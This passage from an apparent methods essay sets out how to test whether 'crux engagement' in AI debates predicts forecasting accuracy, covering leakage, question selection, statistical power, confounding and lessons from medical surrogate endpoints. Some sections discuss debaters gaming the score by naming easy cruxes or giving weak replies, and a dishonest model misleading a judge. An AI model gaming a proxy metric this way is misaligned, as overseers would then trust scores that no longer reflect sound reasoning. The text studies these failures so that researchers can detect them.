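A frozen archive is more reliable because its copies were saved before the forecast date and nobody can update them. *FutureSim* (2026) adopted an archive of 7.36 million news articles after problems turned up with a search service's date filter. Wang and colleagues built an archive of 20.1 million saved news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles.

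The archive also needs its own search tool, because today's search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, although people only began to associate the date with politics in 2021. Restricting debaters to an archive may not reduce accuracy much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models given only the archive improved about four fifths as much as models given both the archive and a screened web search.

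If debaters do use the live web, the person or program that screens the pages should see neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a filter in another system that had access to the answers and withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome.

Blocking prediction markets is also worthwhile, even though a price from before the forecast date isn't leakage. If both debaters look up the price and adopt it, they will converge on a fairly accurate forecast without arguing.

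### Leakage through wording

Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes work out an answer from the fact that the question has already resolved. Suppose the question, written in 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. To prevent this, researchers should keep only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of scoring.

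Questions written from news reports after the event cause more problems. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated questions this way and found that over 40% of those they had selected gave away information about the answer. They had a model rewrite the revealing phrases, then discarded any question that still contained the answer. Rewriting can't fix a question that nobody would have asked beforehand, such as one Paleka and colleagues found about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

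It is better to write questions using only what people knew on the forecast date, and to finalize the text before looking at what happened. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing research questions against later literature, forbids edits after that point because the wording otherwise drifts towards the known outcome. When a question needs a threshold, a fixed rule can supply it. For example, Wang and colleagues asked whether UK growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

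As a check, researchers can train a simple classifier to guess the answers from the wording alone. If it is usually right, the questions aren't testing foresight. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on one set of questions generated from news.

### Questions that argument can inform

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether the UK's Sentencing Bill, introduced on 2 September 2025, would receive Royal Assent by the end of that year. Royal Assent is the formal step that turns a bill into law, so everyone can agree afterwards on whether it happened. In late October 2025, when AI agents gathered the evidence for the forecasts, nobody knew whether it would happen in time. One debater could point to the government's majority, and the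 other to the time the House of Lords usually takes. They could also name a crux, such as whether the bill would reach the Lords by early November.

The question of whether Apple's share price will be above a certain figure on a certain day has an equally clear criterion, and its outcome may be just as uncertain, but the current price already reflects most of what investors know. Bosse and colleagues rule out such questions, along with rolls of a die, because better research and judgement shouldn't consistently produce better forecasts of them. A good debate about Apple's share price would leave the judge no more accurate than a bad one. If the set contained many questions like this, even an excellent metric would appear to fail.

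Researchers can screen for debatable questions by privately collecting the debaters' probabilities beforehand. There is little to debate if both start at 0.9, or if neither can name a sub-question whose answer would noticeably change its forecast. The screening doesn't use outcomes, so it doesn't favour questions with a particular answer, but the results will apply only to questions that pass.

Nobody should remove a question from the set because the models got it wrong. On 76 of Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5, both with and without search. For at least one of these questions, about a film's opening weekend, all the published forecasts were too high. Without such cases, the set would consist of questions on which the public consensus was right, and convergence would look like a better sign of accuracy than it is.

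### Where to get the questions

| Source | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | People write and check the resolution criteria | Limited supply; about 8% of questions end in annulment |
| Polymarket | The price is a strong benchmark for accuracy | Many questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices; some disputed resolutions |
| Manifold, a prediction market where users write the questions | Many subjects | Many questions about users' own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym |
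| ForecastBench | Regular supply of unresolved questions | Many questions come from templates |
| Automatic generation | Researchers choose the topics, dates and quantity | Models make mistakes in writing and resolving questions |

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from forecasting sites and markets and generates the rest from datasets. At publication, 4,375 of its 6,435 available questions were dataset questions written from templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Answering many of these is much like forecasting a price series, so a debate study should mainly use the others. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A debate study should ignore these provisional scores because they reward agreement with the crowd.

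For a large study, automatic generation is probably the most practical source. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 seed texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned them into 14,073 draft questions with precise resolution criteria. The researchers kept only the questions that other agents gave the top rating for quality, for clarity and for whether an agent would be able to resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

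Several months later, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth broke ties. An expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and decided that three should be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions are unusable (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). The agents made four errors on the same sample, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%).

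These are good results, but a resolvable question isn't necessarily worth debating. When expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. People should therefore read the questions before the debates begin.

Resolution errors aren't random either. The agents struggled to establish that an obscure event had not happened, because finding no report of it proves little. The three main agents disagreed on 131 questions. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so a person could settle them in about 28 hours. Checking a random sample of the rest would also be sensible, since agents can agree on a wrong answer.

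### How the choice of questions can create a false result

Most dramatic events that people ask about don't happen. Only 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved yes, and only 22% did in a set of 300 that Wang and colleagues took from Polymarket. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

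This could make a worthless metric look valid. Suppose that debates with more crux engagement make the judge more cautious, lowering its probability from 0.4 to 0.3 whatever the debaters say. If 29% of the events happen, the average Brier score improves from 0.218 to 0.206. If half of them happen, it gets worse, from 0.26 to 0.29. The metric passes in the first case because of the mix of questions, even though it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Caution can be hard to beat. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity, always predicting no change did better than individual forecasters.

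One remedy is to include more questions where change is the normal outcome, or where a threshold makes both answers about equally likely. Rewording half the questions ("Will the bill fail to pass?") only helps against a preference for low numbers, since a judge can still do well by expecting nothing to change. The researchers should also report results separately for events that happened and events that didn't. If the metric only tracks caution, higher scores will go with better forecasts for events that didn't happen and worse forecasts for events that did.

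Balancing the set by discarding questions after they resolve would be a mistake. If 30 of 100 events happen and the researchers drop half of the other 70, the share that happened rises to 46%, and a debater's correct forecast of 0.3 looks too low. The balancing has to rely on what people knew before the debates, such as how often similar events had happened.

Another danger is that many questions depend on one event. The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected questions on subjects as varied as taxes, student loans and tariffs. If a metric happened to favour debates that assumed the eventual winner would win, it would appear to succeed on dozens of questions after being right by luck on one event. As a rough estimate, the earlier formula for correlated annotators implies that sixty questions whose outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as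 three independent ones.

Checking for duplicates doesn't remove different questions that depend on the same event. Bosse and colleagues found no duplicates among the pairs they sampled, but 121 of their questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could affect many of those. Wang and colleagues generally allow one main question per group of related events and at most two per conflict. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several separate periods, with a new forecast date each time, so that no single election affects them all. Researchers can also treat related questions as a group when calculating uncertainty, as Zhang and Stadie do for questions from the same source and month.

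The time to resolution also matters. Short-term questions probably depend more on knowing the latest news, and long-term ones on understanding how institutions and economies behave. A metric could work for one kind and fail for the other, so researchers should include both and report the results for each. Comparisons between debate formats or models should also use the same mix of short and long questions. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent sign of leakage in GPT-5.4 that disappeared once they balanced the time to resolution.

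Selecting whatever has resolved so far makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues found a question in an existing dataset about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve early only if the answer was yes. The remedy is to select questions by their scheduled deadline and wait for all of them to resolve, including the ones where nothing happens.

### Including policy disputes from the start

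If researchers want to use the metric on policy disputes, some of the forecasting questions should resemble those disputes. Adding such questions after a metric has passed would mean running more debates and waiting again for the answers. About 35% of Bosse and colleagues' questions were about regulation or government policy, so suitable topics are easy to find.

Questions with the right structure are harder to find. The question about the Sentencing Bill concerns policy, but the answer depends mostly on the parliamentary timetable, so debaters never need to discuss whether shorter sentences would increase crime. A closer match would be a question about whether reoffending will rise within two years of a change in sentencing. Debaters would have to argue about causes, weigh conflicting studies and decide how far experience in one country applies to another.

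The evidence may differ as well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, searching for information improved forecasts in most fields but gave little or no benefit on average in geopolitics. They suggest this is because geopolitical coverage is mostly commentary and competing predictions. The same is true of coverage of many policy disputes. Before the debates, the researchers could have people who haven't seen the outcomes rate how closely each question resembles a policy dispute. They could later check whether the metric works as well on the closest matches as on the rest.

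Bosse and colleagues suggest that future studies ask conditional questions, such as whether a certain result will follow if a policy becomes law. For the inheritance tax, debaters could forecast whether revenue will rise by at least 10% within two years if the government raises the rate. These questions come closest to a real policy choice, but they resolve only if the government goes ahead. If a third of the proposed policies become law, researchers need to hold three debates for each one they can score.

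## Designing the study and calculating whether the metric predicts accuracy

Once the questions are ready, the researchers need forecasts from before and after each debate, and they need the metric scores before anyone knows the outcomes. This order of work gives them both:

1. Each debater and the judge privately state a probability before reading any arguments.
2. The debaters argue, with the same limits on length and web searches for every question.
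3. Each debater and the judge privately state a new probability.
4. The annotator scores the transcript on each process metric.
5. The researchers deposit the forecasts, the scores and a plan for the analysis in a public registry that records the date.
6. When the questions have resolved, the researchers score the forecasts and carry out the plan.

The plan should name one metric and one measure of accuracy as the main test. Three metrics, four measures of accuracy and two scoring rules make 24 possible correlations, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if none of the metrics predicted accuracy.

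If the judge discusses the debate with others afterward, the researchers should record a forecast both before and after that discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one human judge and two AI judges watched a debate and then deliberated. Among the AI judges that mostly started with the right answer, accuracy rose from 84% to 99% after the debate, but after the deliberation it was no longer distinguishable from its starting level. Recording only the first and last answers would have hidden the gain from the debate.

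A forecast may also improve because the judge thought about the question twice. The researchers can measure this by asking a second copy of the judge to reconsider its forecast without seeing a debate.

### Which measure of accuracy to use

| Measure | What it tests | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters' final accuracy | Whether good debates end in good forecasts | Depends heavily on how hard the question was |
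| Accuracy gain | Whether the debate improved the forecast | Depends on how much room there was for improvement |
| Judge's accuracy | Whether someone who relies on the debate ends up well informed | Depends on the judge's ability as well as the debate |
| Advantage of the side that proves right | Whether a debater is more persuasive when arguing for the true answer | Rewards overconfidence when the outcome is uncertain |

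The judge's accuracy gain is usually the best choice for the main test because it compares two forecasts of the same event. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models found few correct answers, failed to recognise them, or talked each other out of them. In one set-up in *When Debate Helps* (2026), at least one model proposed the correct answer at the start on about 85% of questions, but debate improved on a simple majority vote by only 1.64 percentage points.

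The gain depends partly on the judge's starting forecast. If an event happens, a judge who started with a forecast of 0.5 can improve their score by at most 0.25, while one who started at 0.1 can improve by up to 0.81. Forecasts that start out badly wrong will therefore tend to show the largest gains, regardless of the quality of the debate. If debaters also engage more on those questions, engagement will correlate with the gain even if it doesn't improve forecasts. A regression that predicts the final score from both the starting score and the metric avoids this problem by comparing debates that started from the same score.

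Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing ways of supervising AI. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer, so the judge would be very accurate, but the judge would also accept any false answer from a dishonest model. They propose the agent score difference instead. This is the log of the judge's probability for the true answer when a system argues for it, minus the log of the judge's probability for the false answer when a system argues for that. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Because the difference is positive, a system trying to convince the judge does better by telling the truth.

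This works better for quizzes than for forecasts. When two copies of a model make their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate whichever side is right. The difference is then ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability for what actually happens. Suppose the true chance of a Democratic win is 0.7. A judge who says 0.7 can expect a difference of 0.34, but one who says 0.99 can expect 1.84. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence and, unlike the Brier score and log loss, isn't proper. A metric could predict it well just by detecting overconfident judges. The measure is still worth reporting because it concerns the incentive to be honest, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a metric has passed.

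### A study with forecasts before and after deliberation

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, by Schneider and Schramm, is the best existing template for this design, although their AI models did not argue opposite sides. They used all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters held in the second quarter of 2025. Three models forecast each question independently. Each then read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning and made a new forecast. The group's forecast at each stage was the median of the three.

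Diverse groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while identical groups had three copies of one of these models. Schneider and Schramm also gave the models background facts, which Gemini had summarised from comments on Metaculus. In the shared condition, every model received all the facts, and in the divided condition, each received a different part.

| Group | Facts | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p |
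|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Diverse | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation reduced the log loss of diverse groups by about 4% but did not help identical groups. The improvement was the only significant result, and it is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for this. The usual correction would require p to be below 0.0125, and the result also narrowly misses this threshold with Brier scores (p = 0.014).

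The researchers had expected deliberation to help most in the divided condition, where the models could pool what they knew. But models given some or all of the facts forecast no better, within the margin of error, than models given none. So the study can't show whether deliberation pools useful information.

Showing that diversity matters requires comparing diverse groups with identical ones, but Schneider and Schramm tested each condition separately. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference of 0.040 between the groups in the shared condition, with a standard error of about 0.016, which is fairly good evidence. In the divided condition, the difference is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.027, which is weak evidence. Much of the deterioration in the identical groups came from Gemini, the least accurate of the three models. Its log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions,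 while Claude's fell slightly in both. With about 67 questions per model, these differences could easily be chance, but it is possible that weak forecasters get worse when they deliberate among themselves and that diversity has little to do with it.

To test a metric this way, researchers would score each discussion for crux engagement and check whether higher scores went with larger falls in log loss. In the diverse groups with shared facts, the change in log loss had a standard deviation of 0.117. If engagement correlated with improvement at 0.2, log loss would fall by 0.023 more in a discussion one standard deviation above average on engagement than in an average discussion. That is more than the average benefit of deliberation, so a correlation of 0.2 would be worth detecting.

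### How many questions the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, a study needs roughly this many independent questions:

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 194 questions, so a set the size of Schneider and Schramm's is just large enough. For 0.1, it gives about 780. Halving a small correlation roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh(r), is almost equal to r when r is small.

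A correlation of 0.1 or less is quite likely, even for an excellent metric. Take the earlier example of a judge who moves from 0.6 to a correct 0.7, for an expected gain of only 0.01. Suppose half of the debates are useful in this way, the other half leave the judge at 0.6, and a metric perfectly distinguishes the two kinds. Because luck strongly affects the actual gains, the metric's correlation with them would be only 0.08, and the study would need more than 1,300 questions to detect it.

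The correlation is much easier to detect when debates move the judge further. If the useful debates raise the judge's probability for the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.7, the correlation rises to about 0.23, and about 150 questions are enough. Researchers should therefore favour questions on which the debaters start far apart, or on which the same judge's views changed a lot in earlier trials.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups of five about related events, and the gains within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 1.8 times as many questions. Holding more debates on the same question doesn't solve this problem. Ten debates about the same election share one outcome, and if the Democrat wins, the debates that left the judge with the highest probability of a Democratic win will look best.

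### Easy questions and hard questions

A large study can still give a false result if engagement depends on the kind of question. Suppose a study has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with one debate on each. The cruxes of the easy questions are obvious, so 80 of those debates have high engagement, compared with 20 of the debates on hard questions. Forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones, regardless of engagement.

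| | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80 debates, average score 0.10 | 20 debates, average score 0.10 |
| Hard questions | 20 debates, average score 0.24 | 80 debates, average score 0.24 |
| All questions | 100 debates, average score 0.128 | 100 debates, average score 0.212 |

High engagement makes no difference to the Brier score on either kind of question. When the two kinds are pooled, however, it appears to improve the score by 0.084, which is more than the gap between Polymarket and the best model on CruxBench. More data would only make the researchers more confident that this improvement is real.

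In this example, using the accuracy gain would remove the problem if the forecasts had the same average scores before the debates. More generally, the researchers should divide the questions by difficulty and look for the relationship within each group. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for checking the metrics that companies use in online experiments, similarly tests whether the metric and the outcome are related in the same direction in every segment of users. For debates, the researchers have to measure difficulty using something known beforehand, such as the judge's initial uncertainty or the time until the question resolves. Classifying questions as hard because the final forecasts were bad would be circular, since the accuracy of those forecasts is the outcome they are studying.

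The most thorough solution is to hold several debates on each question and compare only those debates with each other. Question difficulty then can't affect the result, because it is the same for every debate being compared. The researchers calculate the correlation between engagement and accuracy separately for each question, then average the correlations. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare automatic scores with human ratings of several models' answers to each item.

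### Single debates and whole systems

All of these are debate-level correlations, which compare single debates. Researchers can also average the engagement and accuracy of each model or debate format over all its debates, and correlate the averages. This system-level correlation is usually much higher, because averaging over hundreds of debates removes most of the luck.

Researchers in machine translation have known about this gap for years. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, a standard measure of a translation's overlap with a human one, correlated with human ratings at above 0.9 when comparing systems that translate into English, but below 0.5 when comparing individual passages. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes the same pattern across several studies of generated text.

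AI judges can also disagree with people on individual comparisons yet rank systems in nearly the same order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges each chose the better answer in about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between systems. They agreed poorly with human voters (median kappa 0.217), but two of them put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did. The study also found that nine systems were too few to tell from a judge's ranking whether its disagreements with people were random or systematic. A judge with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, would be unreliable on any comparison where that bias mattered.

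A high system-level correlation is also imprecise, because there are so few systems. With six systems, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.99. Dai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between crux quality and general capability across eight models, which gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.98. Adding questions makes each system's average more precise, but the correlation's sample size is still the number of systems.

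The choice of systems also matters. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that researchers validate metrics on systems of very different quality, then use them to compare systems that are almost equally good. With 16 summarisation systems, the interval for the correlation between one standard metric and human judgements ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Among pairs of systems whose scores differed by no more than about a typical published improvement, the best estimate of the correlation for a closely related metric was near zero. Someone choosing between two versions of a debate format would have the same difficulty.

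The level of the correlation should match the intended use. Researchers deciding which of two debates about the inheritance tax to trust need a debate-level correlation. A system-level correlation is more relevant to choosing a debate format for thousands of future questions. The two correlations can have opposite signs. For example, stronger models may engage more and forecast better, while each model engages most on the questions it finds hardest.

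### Comparing the metric with cheaper ones

Crux engagement takes a lot of work to measure, so it ought to predict accuracy better than measures that are easy to obtain, such as the length of the debate, the general capability of the models and the confidence of the initial forecasts.

Initial confidence is probably the hardest baseline to beat. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and a forecast of 0.6 has 0.24, so confidence predicts final accuracy before the debate starts. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), AI models determined how prediction-market questions had resolved. When the models were unanimous and highly confident, which happened on nearly half of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. The best method achieved 83.43% accuracy across all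 questions, and deliberation reduced accuracy to about 76%. Confidence is presumably less reliable for events that haven't happened yet, but a metric that needs a full debate should at least outperform it.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) compared two predictors of a model's accuracy. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked models a question about each chart. The more often a model gave the same answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. They then compared this agreement with a measure that takes little compute, the average probability that the model assigned to the words in its answer. Agreement predicted accuracy better for two of the three models and about equally well for the third.

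When two predictors overlap, a partial correlation shows what one adds to the other. Suppose engagement correlates with the accuracy gain at 0.20, length correlates with it at 0.25, and engagement and length correlate with each other at 0.60. The correlation between engagement and the gain among debates of equal length is then:

(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.06

Most of the metric's apparent success came from length. Detecting what remains would take about 1,900 questions.

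If debates are longer because the sides are answering each other's cruxes, adjusting for length also removes some of the effect of engagement. But if word count predicts accuracy as well as crux engagement does, the researchers have no evidence that engagement itself matters. Adjusting for model capability and initial confidence doesn't remove any of the effect of engagement, since both are fixed before the debate starts. The researchers should choose the formula on one set of questions and test it on another, to avoid favouring a complicated combination of predictors that fits by chance.

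### Raising engagement at random

In all these comparisons, the debaters decided how much to engage, so an unmeasured factor could affect both engagement and accuracy. An experiment can rule this out. For each question, the researchers hold several debates between the same models and randomly choose half of them. In those debates, each side must reply to the other's cruxes before making new points. In the rest, both sides have the same number of words but may write about whatever they like. Both groups see the same list of cruxes, because if only the first group saw it, any improvement might come from the information in the list.

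The researchers then check that the rule did raise engagement and compare the judge's accuracy in the two groups. If engagement rose and accuracy didn't, the earlier correlation probably had another cause. If engagement barely rose, they need a stronger rule before they can conclude anything.

The experiment would need about 1,070 questions to detect an improvement of 0.01 in log loss, assuming the difference between the two groups varies from question to question about as much as the changes in Schneider and Schramm's diverse groups with shared facts.

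A positive result would still leave some doubt about the cause. Having to reply to the other side might make debaters read more carefully, which could improve the forecasts whether or not their replies were any good. This matters because the researchers want to use the engagement score to judge other rules, models and subjects, and a score can fail at that even if it correlates well with accuracy in this study.

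### What medicine has learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe. A trial might measure tumour growth, for instance, instead of waiting to see how many patients die of cancer. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where this went wrong. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and regulators approved a drug that reduced the irregular beats, but later trials found that it increased deaths.

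*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the main trial, CAST, enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack. Of these, 755 took one of two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5).

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in debates.

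| Cause | In medicine | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
| A direct effect | The drug harms patients in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure | Training debaters to answer cruxes also teaches them to defend false claims |
| Confounding | Healthier patients do better on both measures | Easy questions have both more engagement and better forecasts |
| A mismatch between individuals | The drug improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome depends on it in others | Training raises engagement on cruxes that were already clear, and not on the ones where it would help |

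A training method's direct effect on accuracy can reverse the predicted result. Suppose that, among ordinary debates, each 0.1 increase in engagement is associated with a 0.005 improvement in Brier score. A new training method raises engagement by 0.3, so the researchers predict an improvement of 0.015. But the method also makes debaters more convincing when they are wrong, which worsens the score by 0.040. Overall, the forecasts get worse by 0.025 even though engagement rose.

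Relying on a surrogate can also lead researchers to abandon a treatment that works. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) includes a simulation in which the treatment improves the outcome by 0.41 while the surrogate suggests a harm of 0.09.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain why doctors shouldn't trust a surrogate just because it predicts the outcome for individual patients. In some women with breast cancer, drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable cancer in the removed tissue, which is called a complete response. These patients go on to have relapses or other serious events at 0.44 times the rate of the other patients. But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events, so a drug that produces more complete responses may not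 be a better drug. One reason could be that patients with less aggressive cancers are more likely both to respond and to stay well, whichever drug they take.

Other surrogates do pass this test. For a different type of breast cancer treatment, the effect on survival without disease explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But a surrogate can also stop working. For advanced bowel cancer, the figure for survival without tumour growth was 98% in an analysis of ten trials from a time when few other treatments were available. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because patients increasingly received other effective treatments once their tumours grew. Giving low-scoring debates an extra round before recording the final forecasts would similarly weaken the link between the metric and accuracy in a debate study.

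The equivalent test for crux engagement would repeat the randomised experiment with many ways of raising engagement, such as new instructions, a moderator, extra rounds and different kinds of training. The researchers would calculate how much each one raised engagement and how much it changed accuracy. If the two effects are correlated across the experiments, researchers can use the engagement score to predict whether the next change to the debates will improve accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a system-level correlation, which compares models that differ in many other ways. It is also expensive, although the researchers could reuse the same questions for every experiment.

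A simpler check comes from *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), which sets out three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. For debates, they are roughly that accuracy rises with engagement, that the new method doesn't lower engagement, and that debates under the new method are at least as accurate as ordinary debates with the same engagement score. The last condition is the main concern, and researchers can test it directly on forecasting questions. If trained debaters with a score of 0.7 produce worse forecasts than untrained debaters with the same score, the condition fails. However, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that conditions verified in one study rule out the paradox in the next only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely.

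### Training systems on the metric

The relationship is especially likely to change if developers train debaters to get high scores. A debater could do this by naming only cruxes that are easy to answer, or by giving a brief reason on every crux, however weak the reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the behaviour that maximises a proxy may not maximise the goal, even when the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. Researchers therefore need to validate the proxy under the same optimisation pressure they plan to apply to it.

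There is more evidence about training models to agree with themselves. In this method, a model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Like crux engagement, agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it predicts accuracy fairly well in ordinary use. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only models with specialised mathematical training improved under this reward. Another model, trained on science questions, improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under this training than under training with correct answers, but accuracy did not rise to match.

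Khanbayov and Kurban's study is the clearest warning against training a model on a metric just because the metric predicts accuracy. They first showed that agreement among a model's answers was a good sign of accuracy. But when they trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that agreement is informative only while a model's mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers, and that training for agreement makes the model repeat the same wrong ones.

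However, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that an imperfect reward can work surprisingly well. It compares how training would change a model if the reward came from majority votes or from correct answers. In five models, both rewards produced changes in the same direction on average. The majority was often wrong, but its mistakes differed from question to question and cancelled out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards also preserved the direction, but reversing the same proportion by a fixed rule based on response length did not. A model trained on correct answers still ended up ahead of one trained on majority votes.

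The errors in a crux-engagement score are likely to be systematic. An annotator that favours fluent replies will do so in every debate, so training on its scores will make debaters more fluent whether or not they address the cruxes. Random disagreements between annotators would do much less damage, although they are easier to see in a reliability check.

It is safer to use the metric only to monitor debates, not to train on it. A model trained only on questions that never resolve, like the one about the inheritance tax, could learn to raise its engagement score in ways that make its reasoning worse, and no outcome would reveal this. Developers who do want to train on the metric should keep including forecasting questions and regularly check, on newly resolved ones, that debates with higher scores still lead to better forecasts.

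## Testing crux engagement and explanation quality against outcomes

Many people in forecasting tournaments explain their forecasts in writing. Once the questions resolve, researchers can check whether anything in the explanations predicted the forecasts' accuracy. This is the closest existing test of whether the content of an argument matters.

Early studies counted features of the text. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used 55,099 explanations from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The accurate forecasters wrote more (about 69 words per explanation, against 47), expressed uncertainty more often, and wrote more about past events. A program given only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Written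 Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) used explanations to determine the crowd's answer to each question without any information about the forecasters.

These differences may not help anyone judge a particular forecast, because a diligent person's long explanations aren't necessarily better than their short ones.

### Sixty reasoning patterns

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to look for reasoning instead of counting words. The explanations come from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers kept each person's first explanation for each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 explanations on 368 questions.

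The researchers described sixty patterns in ordinary language and, for nearly all of them, predicted whether the pattern would go with better or worse forecasts. For example, "statistical reasoning" means using past cases or data to inform the forecast, "simplification bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view, and "timing" means taking account of how long is left before the deadline. Other patterns cover sources, emotion, confidence and the choice of verbs. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation, and scored every pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present. It scored all sixty patterns in one request, and the whole job cost about $400.

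The researchers dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared and combined the rest into a composite score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives zero weight to predictors that add little. They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by subtracting its Brier score from that of the local crowd, the median of up to 11 forecasts that other people had just made on the same question. This largely prevents a forecast from scoring well just because the question was easy. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by comparing the person with others on the same questions and averaging the results over a season.

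In the most demanding test within the tournament, they fitted the weights on one season and applied them to the next. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy over three such pairs of seasons.

| Predictor | Accuracy of single forecasts | Accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of reasoning patterns | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Composite of older text features | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |
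| Forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of the forecaster's updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |

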